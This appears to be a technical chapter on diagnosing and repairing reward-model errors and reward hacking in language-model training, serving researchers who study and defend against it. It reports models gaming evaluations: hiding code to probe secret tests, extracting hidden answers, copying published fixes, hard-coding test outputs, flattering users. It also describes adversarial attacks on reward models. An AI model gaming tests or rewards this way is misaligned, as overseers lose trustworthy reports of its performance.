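METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, a model that METR tested hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software setup.

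| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheats as failures assumes the model cannot solve those tasks honestly, which nobody has tested. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes accepts scores that METR knows are wrong, and gives a figure far beyond the range where it considers its tasks reliable. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

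The figures don't reveal what led the model to cheat. That would require a comparison of training methods, and METR tested a finished model.

### Asking the original raters

If the evaluator overrated the failures and its scores trained or selected the policy, the most useful next step is to apply the original rating procedure to those failures. If the raters also approve of them, the likely problem is the rating standard, but if they reject them, the likely problem is the model that was supposed to reproduce their verdicts. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* calls the exploitation of such a model "reward model hacking."

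The raters need the same instructions, time and information as before, because the test has to estimate L. Experts with a reference solution would estimate V better, but if they reject an answer that the original raters would have approved, a developer might wrongly blame the reward model and pay for more of the same labels.

Raters also make random mistakes, so the test needs ordinary pairs for comparison. Suppose raters see 100 failures, each beside a good answer, and choose the failure 20 times. If they also choose the worse answer in 20 of 100 ordinary pairs, their usual error rate explains the result. If they instead choose the failure 80 times, the standard probably favours it. Raters should not know which pairs contain suspected failures, because knowing may change their verdicts. Raters may also split because the instructions don't cover the case, as with the request to speak as a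 dead parent.

For a written reward, the developer applies the rule by hand. If the code implements the rule without bugs, the evaluator and the label standard agree. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed scoring rules from environments that are too loosely constrained, but warns that the two overlap. If a game agent slips through a wall and reaches the finish, a rule that rewards reaching the finish gives it full marks. This is specification error, although the simplest repair may be to fix the wall.

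### Scoring the base policy by type

The next test uses outcomes sampled from the base policy, before training. The developer sorts them into types, such as correct answers, plain errors and convincing errors, without looking at the scores, then compares each type's average score with the scores of the outcomes it could replace. If a bad type scores higher, training will probably make it more common, as happened with the wrong drawer.

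This test shows when the error arose but not its source. If a familiar failure scores highly, the raters may like it, or the network may never have learned that they don't. The developer still needs the raters to find out which.

A test that finds no failures can mislead if the sample is small. A developer needs about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000. Sorting test cases into broad types can also hide failures. Guan and colleagues had tested their judge on hovers, but only on high ones, so they missed that it failed on low ones.

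Developers can test an evaluator by adding outcomes they know are worthless. *RoboFQE* (2026) presents a method for estimating robot policies' performance from recorded attempts, without running the policies. When the researchers added a random policy that never succeeded, the method ranked the whole set of policies less accurately. They attribute such errors to actions that the recordings don't cover, and distinguish this problem from having too few failures in the recordings. Developers could check a reward model in a similar way by mixing nonsense into ordinary answers and seeing where the model ranks it. A high rank would show that the model can go badly wrong on unfamiliar material, but not that this caused the failure under investigation.

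### Repeating the training with a trusted reward

A developer can also retrain the same base policy with the same method but a trusted reward. If the failure disappears, the evaluator's scores probably caused it. If it remains, the cause may be the policy, the training data or the optimiser.

*Steering RL Training* uses a similar comparison to test remedies for reward hacking. Its main runs use an environment with a loophole, and a baseline run uses a version without it. A successful remedy should bring the hacking rate down to the baseline's without doing worse on the task. An untrained model would be a weaker baseline, because training can change behaviour even without a loophole.

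The result can still be misleading. In Jueng's grid with a pit reward of 5, restoring the correct penalty removes the failure, so someone relying on this test alone would attribute the failure entirely to the reward and miss the weak exploration. Two runs can also differ by chance, which is why Luo and colleagues repeated theirs with several random seeds. And if the trusted reward is given only for complete success, the policy may have less to learn from than it did with the original reward, so a lower failure rate might mean only that the policy changed less.

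The developer should also confirm that training matched its description. In *LocusRL*, the training logs were inconsistent with the declared update rule. Reversing the sign of an extra reward that players received during games sharply changed learning, which showed that the reward had an effect. But with its intended sign, the reward did no better than one given only at the end of the game.

### Adding fresh labels

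If the raters rejected the failures, the evaluator's judgments differ from theirs. We still need to determine whether the evaluator had too few labels overall or too few on these outcomes.

To distinguish extrapolation from fitting error, the developer has the original raters label a sample of the current policy's responses, refits the evaluator with those labels, and tests it on other responses from the same policy. As a control, the developer repeats the test with the same number of new labels on the base policy's responses instead. If only the labels on the current policy's responses reduce the error, the cause is extrapolation. If both sets help about equally, the evaluator probably had too little data overall, which is fitting error. If neither helps, the network may be unable to represent the raters' standard, or there may still be too few labels.

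The held-out responses should come from different prompts than the responses used for refitting. Otherwise the two sets may be nearly identical, and the evaluator could pass by memorising. The developer should also compare the refitted scores with a trusted measure of the target. Raters who like flattery would label flattering answers consistently, so an evaluator refitted to their labels would do very well on this test even if it rewards flattery.

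A pass applies only to the current policy. More training against the refitted evaluator may lead to a different error, so the developer has to repeat the test after another round.

### Comparing separately trained evaluators

One test is to compare several evaluators trained to the same standard from different training samples and starting networks. They should agree where the labels constrain them and may disagree elsewhere. If they agree on ordinary responses but disagree on the failures, extrapolation error is likely. The test needs no new human labels.

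A second evaluator can also reveal lucky scores. In the earlier best-of-100 example, the winner scored 3.55 on average. A second evaluator with the same amount of independent error would give it an average of only 1.77, which is its true average value. The drop would show the developer that much of the original score was luck.

Agreement among evaluators is weaker evidence because they may all be right, share the raters' mistake, or share a weakness from similar training. For example, both reward models on the drawer task encouraged opening the wrong drawer.

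Disagreement between evaluators also needs careful interpretation. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) compared a reward model with a compressed version that stored the parameters less precisely. Each version picked the best of 64 candidate answers to each of 1,000 problems. They picked different candidates on 50.3% of the problems, but in 90.7% of those cases the two candidates had the same final answer, so the final answer changed on only about 5% of problems. Some of the different picks were due to tied scores. Five further comparisons of reward models with their compressed versions showed the same pattern. These comparisons did not involve independently trained evaluators, but the same caution applies to such evaluators. A developer should check whether evaluators disagree about quality before drawing conclusions from their different choices.

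### From symptom to cause

The table is for developers who have already checked the failures against the target. It lists likely causes, and more than one row can apply to the same incident.

| Symptom | Test and result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The policy acts skilfully in new situations but scores low | More varied training situations remove the behaviour, with the same reward | Goal misgeneralisation |
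| A model cheats on tests described in its prompt | Cheating persists after training that never rewards it | Task gaming with another source, such as the reasoning that training reinforced |
| Failures score high | The original raters approve them, or the written rule gives them full marks | Specification error |
| Failures score high and resemble the evaluator's training data | Raters reject them, and more labels of the old kind reduce the error | Fitting error |
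| Failures score high and are unlike the evaluator's training data | Raters reject them, fresh labels help most, and separately trained evaluators disagree | Extrapolation error |
| Quality falls as best-of-N draws more samples | The winners' scores drop when a second evaluator rescores them | Lucky scores if the winners are familiar, extrapolation error if they are not |
| Failures become more common during training | They become just as common with a trusted reward | The policy, the training data or the optimiser |

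### Apologies that the reward model overrated

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this until training collapsed. The scores were clearly wrong, and they had trained the policy, so the next step would be to ask the raters.

If raters compare 100 profuse apologies from the final policy with plain, useful answers and choose the useful answer 95 times, the reward model has departed from their standard. If the developer instead adds one needless apology to a copy of each of 100 ordinary answers, raters might prefer the copy 65 times. Indifferent raters would choose it about 50 times, so these raters seem to mildly like apologies, a preference the designers don't share.

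This case would combine both errors. The raters' mild preference for apologies would have made apologetic responses win many comparisons, and the reward model would have extrapolated that preference far beyond anything the raters had seen. Fresh labels on the profuse apologies would correct the extrapolation, which is the larger error. The policy would probably still make a single needless apology, because the new labels would still reflect the raters' preference. New instructions for the raters would change nothing until somebody relabelled the data and refitted the reward model.

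The paper's remedy updates the reward model during training, using information from the policy's internal states. If the apologies stopped, that would be welcome, but it wouldn't show how raters judge them.

### A search model that stopped finding answers

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for searching, citations that looked well grounded, correct formatting and a correct answer. During training, its reward stayed near 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers doubled the maximum response length to check whether the limit was the cause, but the collapse happened again.

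*What Broke & Why* takes this as proof that the structure of the reward was the root cause. The experiment rules out the old length limit as the cause, but other explanations could still hold. The reward formula is better evidence, because the model could earn points without answering correctly. Suppose, using invented weights, that a correct answer earns 0.5 and everything else earns up to 0.4. A model that is right 26.8% of the time and earns 0.3 from everything else averages 0.43, while one that is right only 19.9% of the time but earns the full 0.4 averages 0.50.

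The points may still contain more than one kind of error. If code counts the searches and checks the format, it applies the developers' rule exactly, so any points for useless searching are specification error. The same is true of points for bad citations if code checks only the citations' form. If a learned judge decides whether the citations look grounded, however, it may be accepting some that a person following the same instructions would reject, and the developers would need such a person to check them. A further run that awarded points for searches, format and citations only when the answer was correct would test the proposed cause directly. If accuracy still fell, the developers would have to look for a cause outside the reward's structure.

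## Repairing a misspecified reward

If the original raters approve of a failure, or a written rule gives it full marks, the label standard is wrong. The developer then has to change what the rule rewards or how the raters judge. Collecting more data under the old standard only makes the evaluator repeat the mistake more reliably.

Suppose, as in the apology example, that raters prefer an answer with a needless apology to the same answer without one 65% of the time. In a sample of 10 comparisons, the plain answer has a 9% chance of winning most of them, and a reward model fitted to that sample would score the plain answer higher by chance. In a sample of 100, the chance is below 0.1%. As the sample grows, the fitted score gap approaches ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, in favour of the apology. The extra labels bring E − L close to zero but don't change L − V.

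A written rule has no sampling error to reduce. The Lego robot's reward function would give too much reward for a flipped block on the millionth attempt, just as it did on the first. New labels do help if they come from a different procedure, such as raters working with a reference solution, but then the improvement comes from the procedure, not the number of labels.

### Points that depend on a correct answer

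The search model's reward in the previous section stayed steady while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* gives both the original reward formula and its replacement.

The reward was a weighted sum of five terms. The main one was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model's answer overlaps with the reference answer. Verma added the others because accuracy alone cannot distinguish a model that looks things up from one that answers from memory, and memory fails on unfamiliar questions. A grounding term rewarded answers whose words appeared in the retrieved passages, and three others penalized tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. The book sometimes describes the model as earning points by searching a lot, but the formula penalizes searches. By step 1,000, the model made about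 one search per question and scored about 88% on grounding, but its answers were getting worse.

The new reward is

F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so a wrong answer gets no reward for looking well grounded. With the invented weights from the previous section and a simple sum, the less accurate model averaged 0.50 and the more accurate one 0.43. If the other points count only when the answer is correct, the averages become 0.18 and 0.21, and training favours the more accurate model.

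The gate removes the exploit only for answers with an F1 of zero, although Verma argues that it removes it altogether. If good behaviour is worth up to 0.4, an answer with an F1 of 0.5 and perfect behaviour scores 0.62, while one with an F1 of 0.6 and no behaviour points scores 0.60, so the model can still gain reward by giving up a little accuracy to appear well behaved. The gate also cancels the penalties on wrong answers, so a wrong answer after twenty pointless searches gets the same score as a wrong answer after one. On tasks where nearly every answer is wrong, the gate removes the behaviour terms from nearly every score, and the model learns almost nothing from them.

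Verma reports that the hacking stopped. In a comparison of reward designs, training with the ungated sum did not collapse, but performance was worse and declined. When trained on F1 alone, the model made huge numbers of useless tool calls and training collapsed, so deleting the exploitable terms would have been a poor repair.

It is unclear how much accuracy the gate recovered. Two evaluations of the best gated model, each with 500 questions per data set, gave average accuracies of about 30.8% and 23.1%, one above and one below the original model's early score of 26.8%. Verma does not resolve the discrepancy. The gated model also used a separate method to keep its outputs varied, so even consistent results would not show the effect of the gate alone.

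Changing the environment is sometimes easier than changing the reward formula. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes coding agents that were asked to repair a software project but found the published fix and copied it. Their code passed the tests and earned a high reward, although they had not worked out the repair from the bug report. In response, the developers prepared the training environments, screened them for exploits and audited runs throughout training. They also trained the model on examples in which it reconsidered such a shortcut and returned to the task. The re-rendered Robometer reward was a similar repair, because re-rendering put the wrong drawer back before scoring.

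### Rubric Dropout

For open-ended tasks, developers often give a language-model judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Many criteria are generic, such as "well-organized", and recur across thousands of prompts. A policy that learns a shortcut for satisfying such a criterion can earn credit for it on every prompt that includes it.

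Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, propose leaving out some of the criteria at random:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt.
2. The judge marks every response on every criterion.
3. The program drops a random share of the criteria, typically 30% to 50%, but keeps at least three.
4. It scores all 16 responses on the criteria that remain, so that they are comparable, and reinforces the responses that beat the group's average.
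5. It draws a new random subset at the next training step.

Evaluation always uses the whole rubric.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science prompts with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on a different benchmark in the same field, where both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the responses. They treated Sonnet's score as the gold score but did not train on it because Sonnet costs about 20 times as much.

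Without dropout, the medical gold score of the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table shows this model's results in percentages. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600, and the gap is the training judge's score minus the gold score over the same period.

| Criteria dropped | Medical: peak gold | Late gold | Gap | Science: peak gold | Late gold | Gap |
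|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout hardly changed the peaks but reduced the decline afterwards. On the science benchmark, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 points without it. A developer who could stop at the peak would gain little from dropout, at least on the medical task. But a developer needs the expensive judge to find the peak and can use dropout without it. The benefit was less consistent in smaller models. For the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, 50% dropout left the late medical gold score unchanged and slightly widened the gap.

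Dropout does not correct the rubric. If no criterion checks the dose of a drug, no random subset of the criteria will check it either. Yang and colleagues show that when the program drops each criterion independently with probability f, one response's expected lead over another is 1 − f times its lead under the full rubric, so the same responses win on average.

Dropping criteria changes how steadily a response wins. Suppose a response leads by 6 points and the program drops half the criteria at random at each step. The expected lead is 3. If the 6 points come from one heavily weighted criterion, the lead is 6 in half of the steps and 0 in the other half, a standard deviation of 3. If they come from six criteria worth 1 point each, the standard deviation is only about 1.2. The training signal is therefore noisier for a trick that satisfies a single criterion than for a response that is better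 on many criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. If two criteria both reward tidy formatting and the program drops each independently with probability 0.5, both disappear in only a quarter of the steps. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops each group together, so the credit for tidy formatting disappears in half of the steps. Block Dropout improved the gold score further at every model size in both fields.

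Dropout might only delay the damage, as a weaker optimiser would. To check, Yang and colleagues ran two of the 8-billion-parameter conditions for longer and compared them at points where the training judge gave both the same amount of undeserved credit. After the first pass through the data, the dropout run had the higher gold score at every point on the medical task, by 0.2 to 2.5 points, and at nearly every point on the science task. This suggests that dropout does more than delay the damage, though the comparison used only one run per condition.

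It is also unclear how much of the problem was in the rubrics. On each benchmark, the two judges marked responses against the same criteria, so the gap between their scores measures disagreement about whether responses met those criteria. Most of that disagreement comes from the weaker judge misapplying the standard, E − L. The fall in the gold score could come from the same misjudgments during training or from training rubrics that omitted what the benchmark's designers cared about, and the experiment does not separate the two. Dropout makes either kind of error harder to exploit, which is useful when a developer does not know which one is present. A developer could instead rewrite the rubrics, for instance by adding criteria that penalise known tricks, but Yang and colleagues avoided this because of the work it takes.

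### Helping raters see the flaw

Raters approve of convincing falsehoods because they do not notice the errors in them. In assisted evaluation, a model helps raters find these errors. It may write a critique that points to a specific step or claim for the rater to check. In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and attack each other's, and the rater decides which answer is right. The rater only has to recognise an error once a model has pointed it out. Debate also relies on true objections being easier to defend than false ones.

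Either method changes L, so it can correct errors that collecting more ordinary labels cannot. How much critiques help depends on how much more often they lead raters to reject a falsehood than a correct answer, as the four-answer example shows. With the odd string already corrected and a beta of 0.25, 73% of answers were correct and 24% were convincing falsehoods, because raters gave both types a 1. Suppose critiques lead raters to reject 80% of the falsehoods and 10% of the correct answers, and that each type's score becomes its approval rate. Correct answers then make up 93% of answers and convincing falsehoods 1.9%. If critiques instead lead raters to reject only 10% of each type, the shares barely change.

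Whether real critiques reach that standard has to be tested, and recent work on critiques often tests something else. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues describes methods that feed model-written critiques to a reward model, train a reward model to write a critique along with its score, or have it reason before it judges. These methods can make a reward model less dependent on surface features such as length. But if the training labels come from unassisted raters, a model that fits those labels better will still learn to approve what the raters approved. Improvements from these methods are evidence about E − L and do not show that people's verdicts improve.

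To test whether critiques help raters, a developer can plant known errors in some answers, have some raters judge with critiques and others without, and count both the errors each group misses and the good answers it rejects. Counting only the errors caught would favour a critic that objects to everything.

An AI critic has its own risks. Wang and colleagues warn that an AI evaluator passes on its blind spots, and that evaluators and policies trained together can develop the same ones. A critic that resembles the policy may therefore miss the same errors. If developers train the critic to win raters' approval, it too is optimised against the raters and may learn to raise objections that sound good.

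An easier change is to ask raters narrower questions. Wang and colleagues describe data sets with separate ratings for different aspects of quality, and reward models trained on people's judgments of each step of a solution. A rater who checks every step of a mathematical argument can mark it down for invalid reasoning even when the answer is right, but only if the rater can recognise the faulty step.

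### Inoculation prompting

If a developer knows that a reward is flawed but cannot fix it before training, they can use inoculation prompting. This method keeps the reward or the training examples unchanged and adds an instruction that requests the bad behaviour. The developer removes the instruction after training, hoping that the model has learned to behave badly only when asked.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by fine-tuning small language models on example answers. In the coding experiment, every training answer was a hack that returned the expected output for the one visible test and failed on other inputs. The researchers added an instruction asking for that kind of program. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. It could presumably still learn Python syntax and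 how to follow a request from the hacks. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports results for larger models on the same kind of task, using a version of the method that mixes in some clean examples without the extra instruction. The table shows how often each model hard-coded its answers on new problems.

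| Model | No inoculation, ordinary prompts | Inoculated, ordinary prompts | Untrained, asked to hard-code | Inoculated, asked to hard-code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.3% | 4.9% | 31.5% | 75.6% |
| Gemma | 98.5% | 5.3% | 96.9% | 80.1% |
| OLMo | 87.1% | 5.7% | 40.1% | 80.9% |

The drop under ordinary prompts is very large, but the clean examples may account for part of it, and a developer who cannot reliably identify clean answers could not supply them. The main limit, shown in the last column, is that the behaviour has not gone away, and two of the three models now hard-code on request far more readily than they did before training. In a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues found that broader misbehaviour also persisted and that a system prompt as simple as "You are evil" could bring it back.

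Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type and that the developer removes after training. This cut the rate of hard-coding on request to 29.7% for Qwen and 10.4% for OLMo, but only to 73.7% for Gemma, and typed descriptions of hard-coding still triggered it in Qwen and Gemma. Inoculation was less effective against sycophancy. The English instruction reduced the rate at which Qwen affirmed users' wrong answers from 29.8% to 17.7% and left OLMo's almost unchanged at about 15%. The new token did worse than the instruction on both models.

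Wichers and colleagues list other limits. The developer must know about the bad behaviour in advance to describe it. Small changes in wording also matter. An instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy much more than one to "respond" as if it was correct. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection may weaken as training continues.

Their experiments used fixed examples, whereas reward hacking usually arises in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own. Results in reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt while the extra instruction was present and almost never once it was gone. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a larger model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Models told that hacking was acceptable still learned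 to hack, but on tests of broader misalignment, such as framing a colleague for misconduct, they scored about as low as models that never hacked. The same paper cites a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit. Africa and Holmes call the protection against hacking in reinforcement learning only partial, citing *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*. That paper compares remedies in a coding environment with editable tests and a medical one that partly rewards sycophancy.

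A related proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), labels the training data with descriptions of the evaluation, so that a model trained under weak evaluation might generalise to stronger evaluation. The only evidence for it so far comes from two small proof-of-concept experiments.

According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. It makes sense as a backup, but it leaves E, L and V unchanged, so the developer still cannot trust the flawed score to pick the best response or to report how well the model is doing.

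### Every repaired reward is still a proxy

Repairing a reward can make a given amount of optimisation much safer, but no repair makes unlimited optimisation safe, because almost no proxy is strictly unhackable. The repaired reward will have errors too, and further optimisation will exploit them.

Raising the correlation between proxy and true reward increases the true gain guaranteed by the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² divergence of 4 from the base policy, the guaranteed true gain is −0.25. If a repair raises the correlation to 0.95 and nothing else changes, the guarantee becomes (1 − √(0.0975 × 4))/0.95, or about 0.40. The reward is still imperfect, but the same movement away from the base policy is now guaranteed to increase the true reward. A KL penalty or early stopping can limit that movement, and a better reward lets the developer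 loosen the limit.

The more practical worry is that a repair replaces one error with another. Rescoring the old failures cannot reveal the new error, because the developer designed the repair around those failures. When Verma dropped the behaviour terms, the model could no longer earn points for looking well grounded, and it made excessive calls to the search tool instead. So the developer has to train a new policy against the repaired reward and inspect its behaviour, especially in the highest-scoring outcomes.

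Someone also has to judge those outcomes by a standard that was not used in the repair, such as experts with reference solutions or a stronger judge from a different developer. If raters now work with critiques, the check should not use the critic that wrote them. The check should count all bad outcomes, not just the type that prompted the repair, since a fall in flattery is no improvement if confident falsehoods rise by as much. It should also run throughout training, because the medical policy's gold score had already peaked by step 240 of 600.

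For inoculated models, the check has to include prompts that request the bad behaviour, in several wordings, because ordinary prompts would reveal only the 4.9%, not the 75.6%. Asking the model about its views is a poor substitute. Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then defended that view under questioning and in debate, but after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not been inoculated.

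## Helping an evaluator judge unfamiliar outcomes

If an evaluator scores an outcome highly but the original raters reject it, and the outcome is unlike anything in the evaluator's training data, then the evaluator has generalized the raters' standard badly, and the standard itself doesn't need to change. The developer can train the evaluator on labels for the new cases or rely less on its scores for them.

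### Labels on the current policy's responses

The most direct remedy is to have raters compare responses from the policy as training changes it. In the four-answer example, 100 responses from the base policy have only about a 10% chance of including the odd string D. The policy trained at a beta of 0.25 produces D about 88 times in 100, so labelling the same number of its responses would yield dozens of comparisons in which raters reject D.

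*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes the two ways of collecting data. In offline RLHF, all the comparisons come from the base policy, and the fitted reward model doesn't influence them. In online RLHF, the current policy writes the responses in each round, raters compare them, and the developer refits the reward model on all the data so far. The refitted model then determines the next round's policy. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues for the online version because the coverage of a fixed data set limits what offline training can achieve.

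Researchers collected human labels during training before anyone applied RLHF to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared one- to two-second video clips of the agent's behaviour while the agent kept training and the reward model kept updating on their choices. A simulated robot learned to backflip from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

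Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. A program generated the labels from the game's true reward, so L and V were identical and the whole error was in E − L. They explain that the agent's behaviour changed during training, so a reward model fitted to early clips captured only part of the true reward.

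In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind use a recent version of this approach, updating the reward model and the language model as each batch of choices arrives. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect a million labels to match a billion. Fresh labels may account for only part of the saving, because the method also uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to guide exploration and adds a small positive amount to every training signal. The comparison also measures how efficiently the method uses labels, not how hard the reward model is to exploit.

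If the prompts change, fresh responses to the old ones don't help much. An evaluator that misgrades replies in Swahili needs comparisons in Swahili, even if the policy has not changed.

### Which comparisons to keep

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether a developer should keep comparisons from earlier policies after several rounds of labelling. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and much smaller reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of raters. In each round, they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, then fitted a new reward model to the latest comparisons only, to all the comparisons so far, or to a sample from every round, with the total held constant.

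Pooling all the comparisons gave much higher gold rewards than the alternatives. Over-optimisation tended to shrink with each round, but the gains diminished after the third. A little over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every setting.

Pooling may help because the combined data include responses from several policies. A reward model fitted only to the latest responses could stop penalizing an earlier exploit, and the policy could return to it. But by the fourth round, the pooled data set is four times as large as the latest one, and Gao and colleagues found that extra comparisons help even when they all come from one policy. The benefit of variety is therefore hard to separate from the benefit of quantity.

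Correcting the reward model did not always correct the policy. Restarting each round from the base policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that carried over training from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. One likely reason is that a policy that almost always produces the exploit rarely samples a better response for training to reinforce.

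### Searching for errors before the policy finds them

Fresh labelling corrects an error only after the policy has started to exploit it. In adversarial training, the developer deliberately searches for overrated responses and adds them to the evaluator's training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this with a method called Adv-RM:

1. They fit two reward models to the same comparisons with different random seeds.
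2. They train an attacking policy to write responses that the first model scores above the base policy's average and the second scores very low.
3. They keep the successful attacks on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary responses.
4. They pair each attack with an ordinary response that scores above average, mark the ordinary response as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons.
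5. They train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

The attacking policy also found faults in three leading reward models, though it used a different reward model as the second scorer for these attacks. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B rewarded text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed the attacks in 100% of the pairs they saw for Skywork's model, 83% for Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for Nemotron 340B.

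In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments with human preference data, policies trained against an Adv-RM reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one. In a separate test with a gold model, the best gold reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a smaller decline after the peak. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed most of the improvement. Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours in total, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

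The method labels the added pairs without raters by assuming that a response is bad if one reward model scores it high and another scores it very low. This saves money, but an unusual good response could be marked as worse in the training data. Having raters check a sample of the attacks would reduce that risk. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the trained policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

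A simpler way to widen the data is to add comparisons that reuse responses to other prompts, which teaches the reward model to score irrelevant answers lower. Bukharin and colleagues found that this method, RRM, was a strong competitor to Adv-RM, although its training was less stable. A developer can use both methods.

### Using the policy's internal states

Raters are slow, and retraining a whole reward model at every step takes a lot of compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* therefore proposes R2M, which updates a small part of the reward model throughout training and needs no new labels. R2M was the remedy tried on the reward model that overrated apologies.

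An ordinary reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, from which a final layer calculates the score. R2M also uses the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers in the policy's last layer as it processes the same text. A small attention module picks out information from these states and combines it with the reward model's numbers. At the start of training, the score depends almost entirely on the reward model's numbers, and the weight on the policy's states increases over time.

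After each policy update, R2M takes a group of responses to the same prompt and treats the highest-scoring one as better than the lowest-scoring one. It then updates the attention module and the final layer to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss on that pair. A second term in the loss pushes the scores within the group apart, because they otherwise tend to become almost identical late in training.

The table shows win rates for policies trained with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. The chat results are corrected for length and come from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. The summary results come from a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

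| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Final layer updated on its own rankings | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Full R2M did best on both tasks. Updating the final layer on its own rankings, without the policy's states, improved results on chat but worsened them on summaries. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered R2M's chat result to 25.4%, so the states seem to provide useful information once the attention module has been trained to use them.

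It is less clear whether R2M corrects extrapolation errors. Its training pairs come from the reward model's scores, so if a profuse apology scores highest, the update treats the apology as the better response. R2M could correct this error only if the policy's states contained enough information about quality. They may contain some, since *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that responses with the same preference label had more similar states than those with different labels.

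R2M's accuracy at predicting preferences also rose from 69.2% to 78.6% during the Llama run, compared with 72.3% for the fixed reward model. But that test used held-out comparisons from an existing data set, not the trained policy's own responses. Having raters judge the policy's highest-scoring responses would test extrapolation better.

### Reward models that agree until optimisation

A developer who can't get enough new labels has to work out which scores to distrust. One approach is to use an ensemble, which combines the scores of several evaluators for the same task.

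Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much such evaluators differ. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar comparisons, the reward models were nearly interchangeable. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

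Reward models with different pretraining diverged on the responses that optimisation selected. Two such models chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. Models pretrained differently from the one that picked the winner also gave it a significantly lower score, which suggests that they were not just choosing among equally good candidates. Reinforcement learning made the reward models' rankings disagree further.

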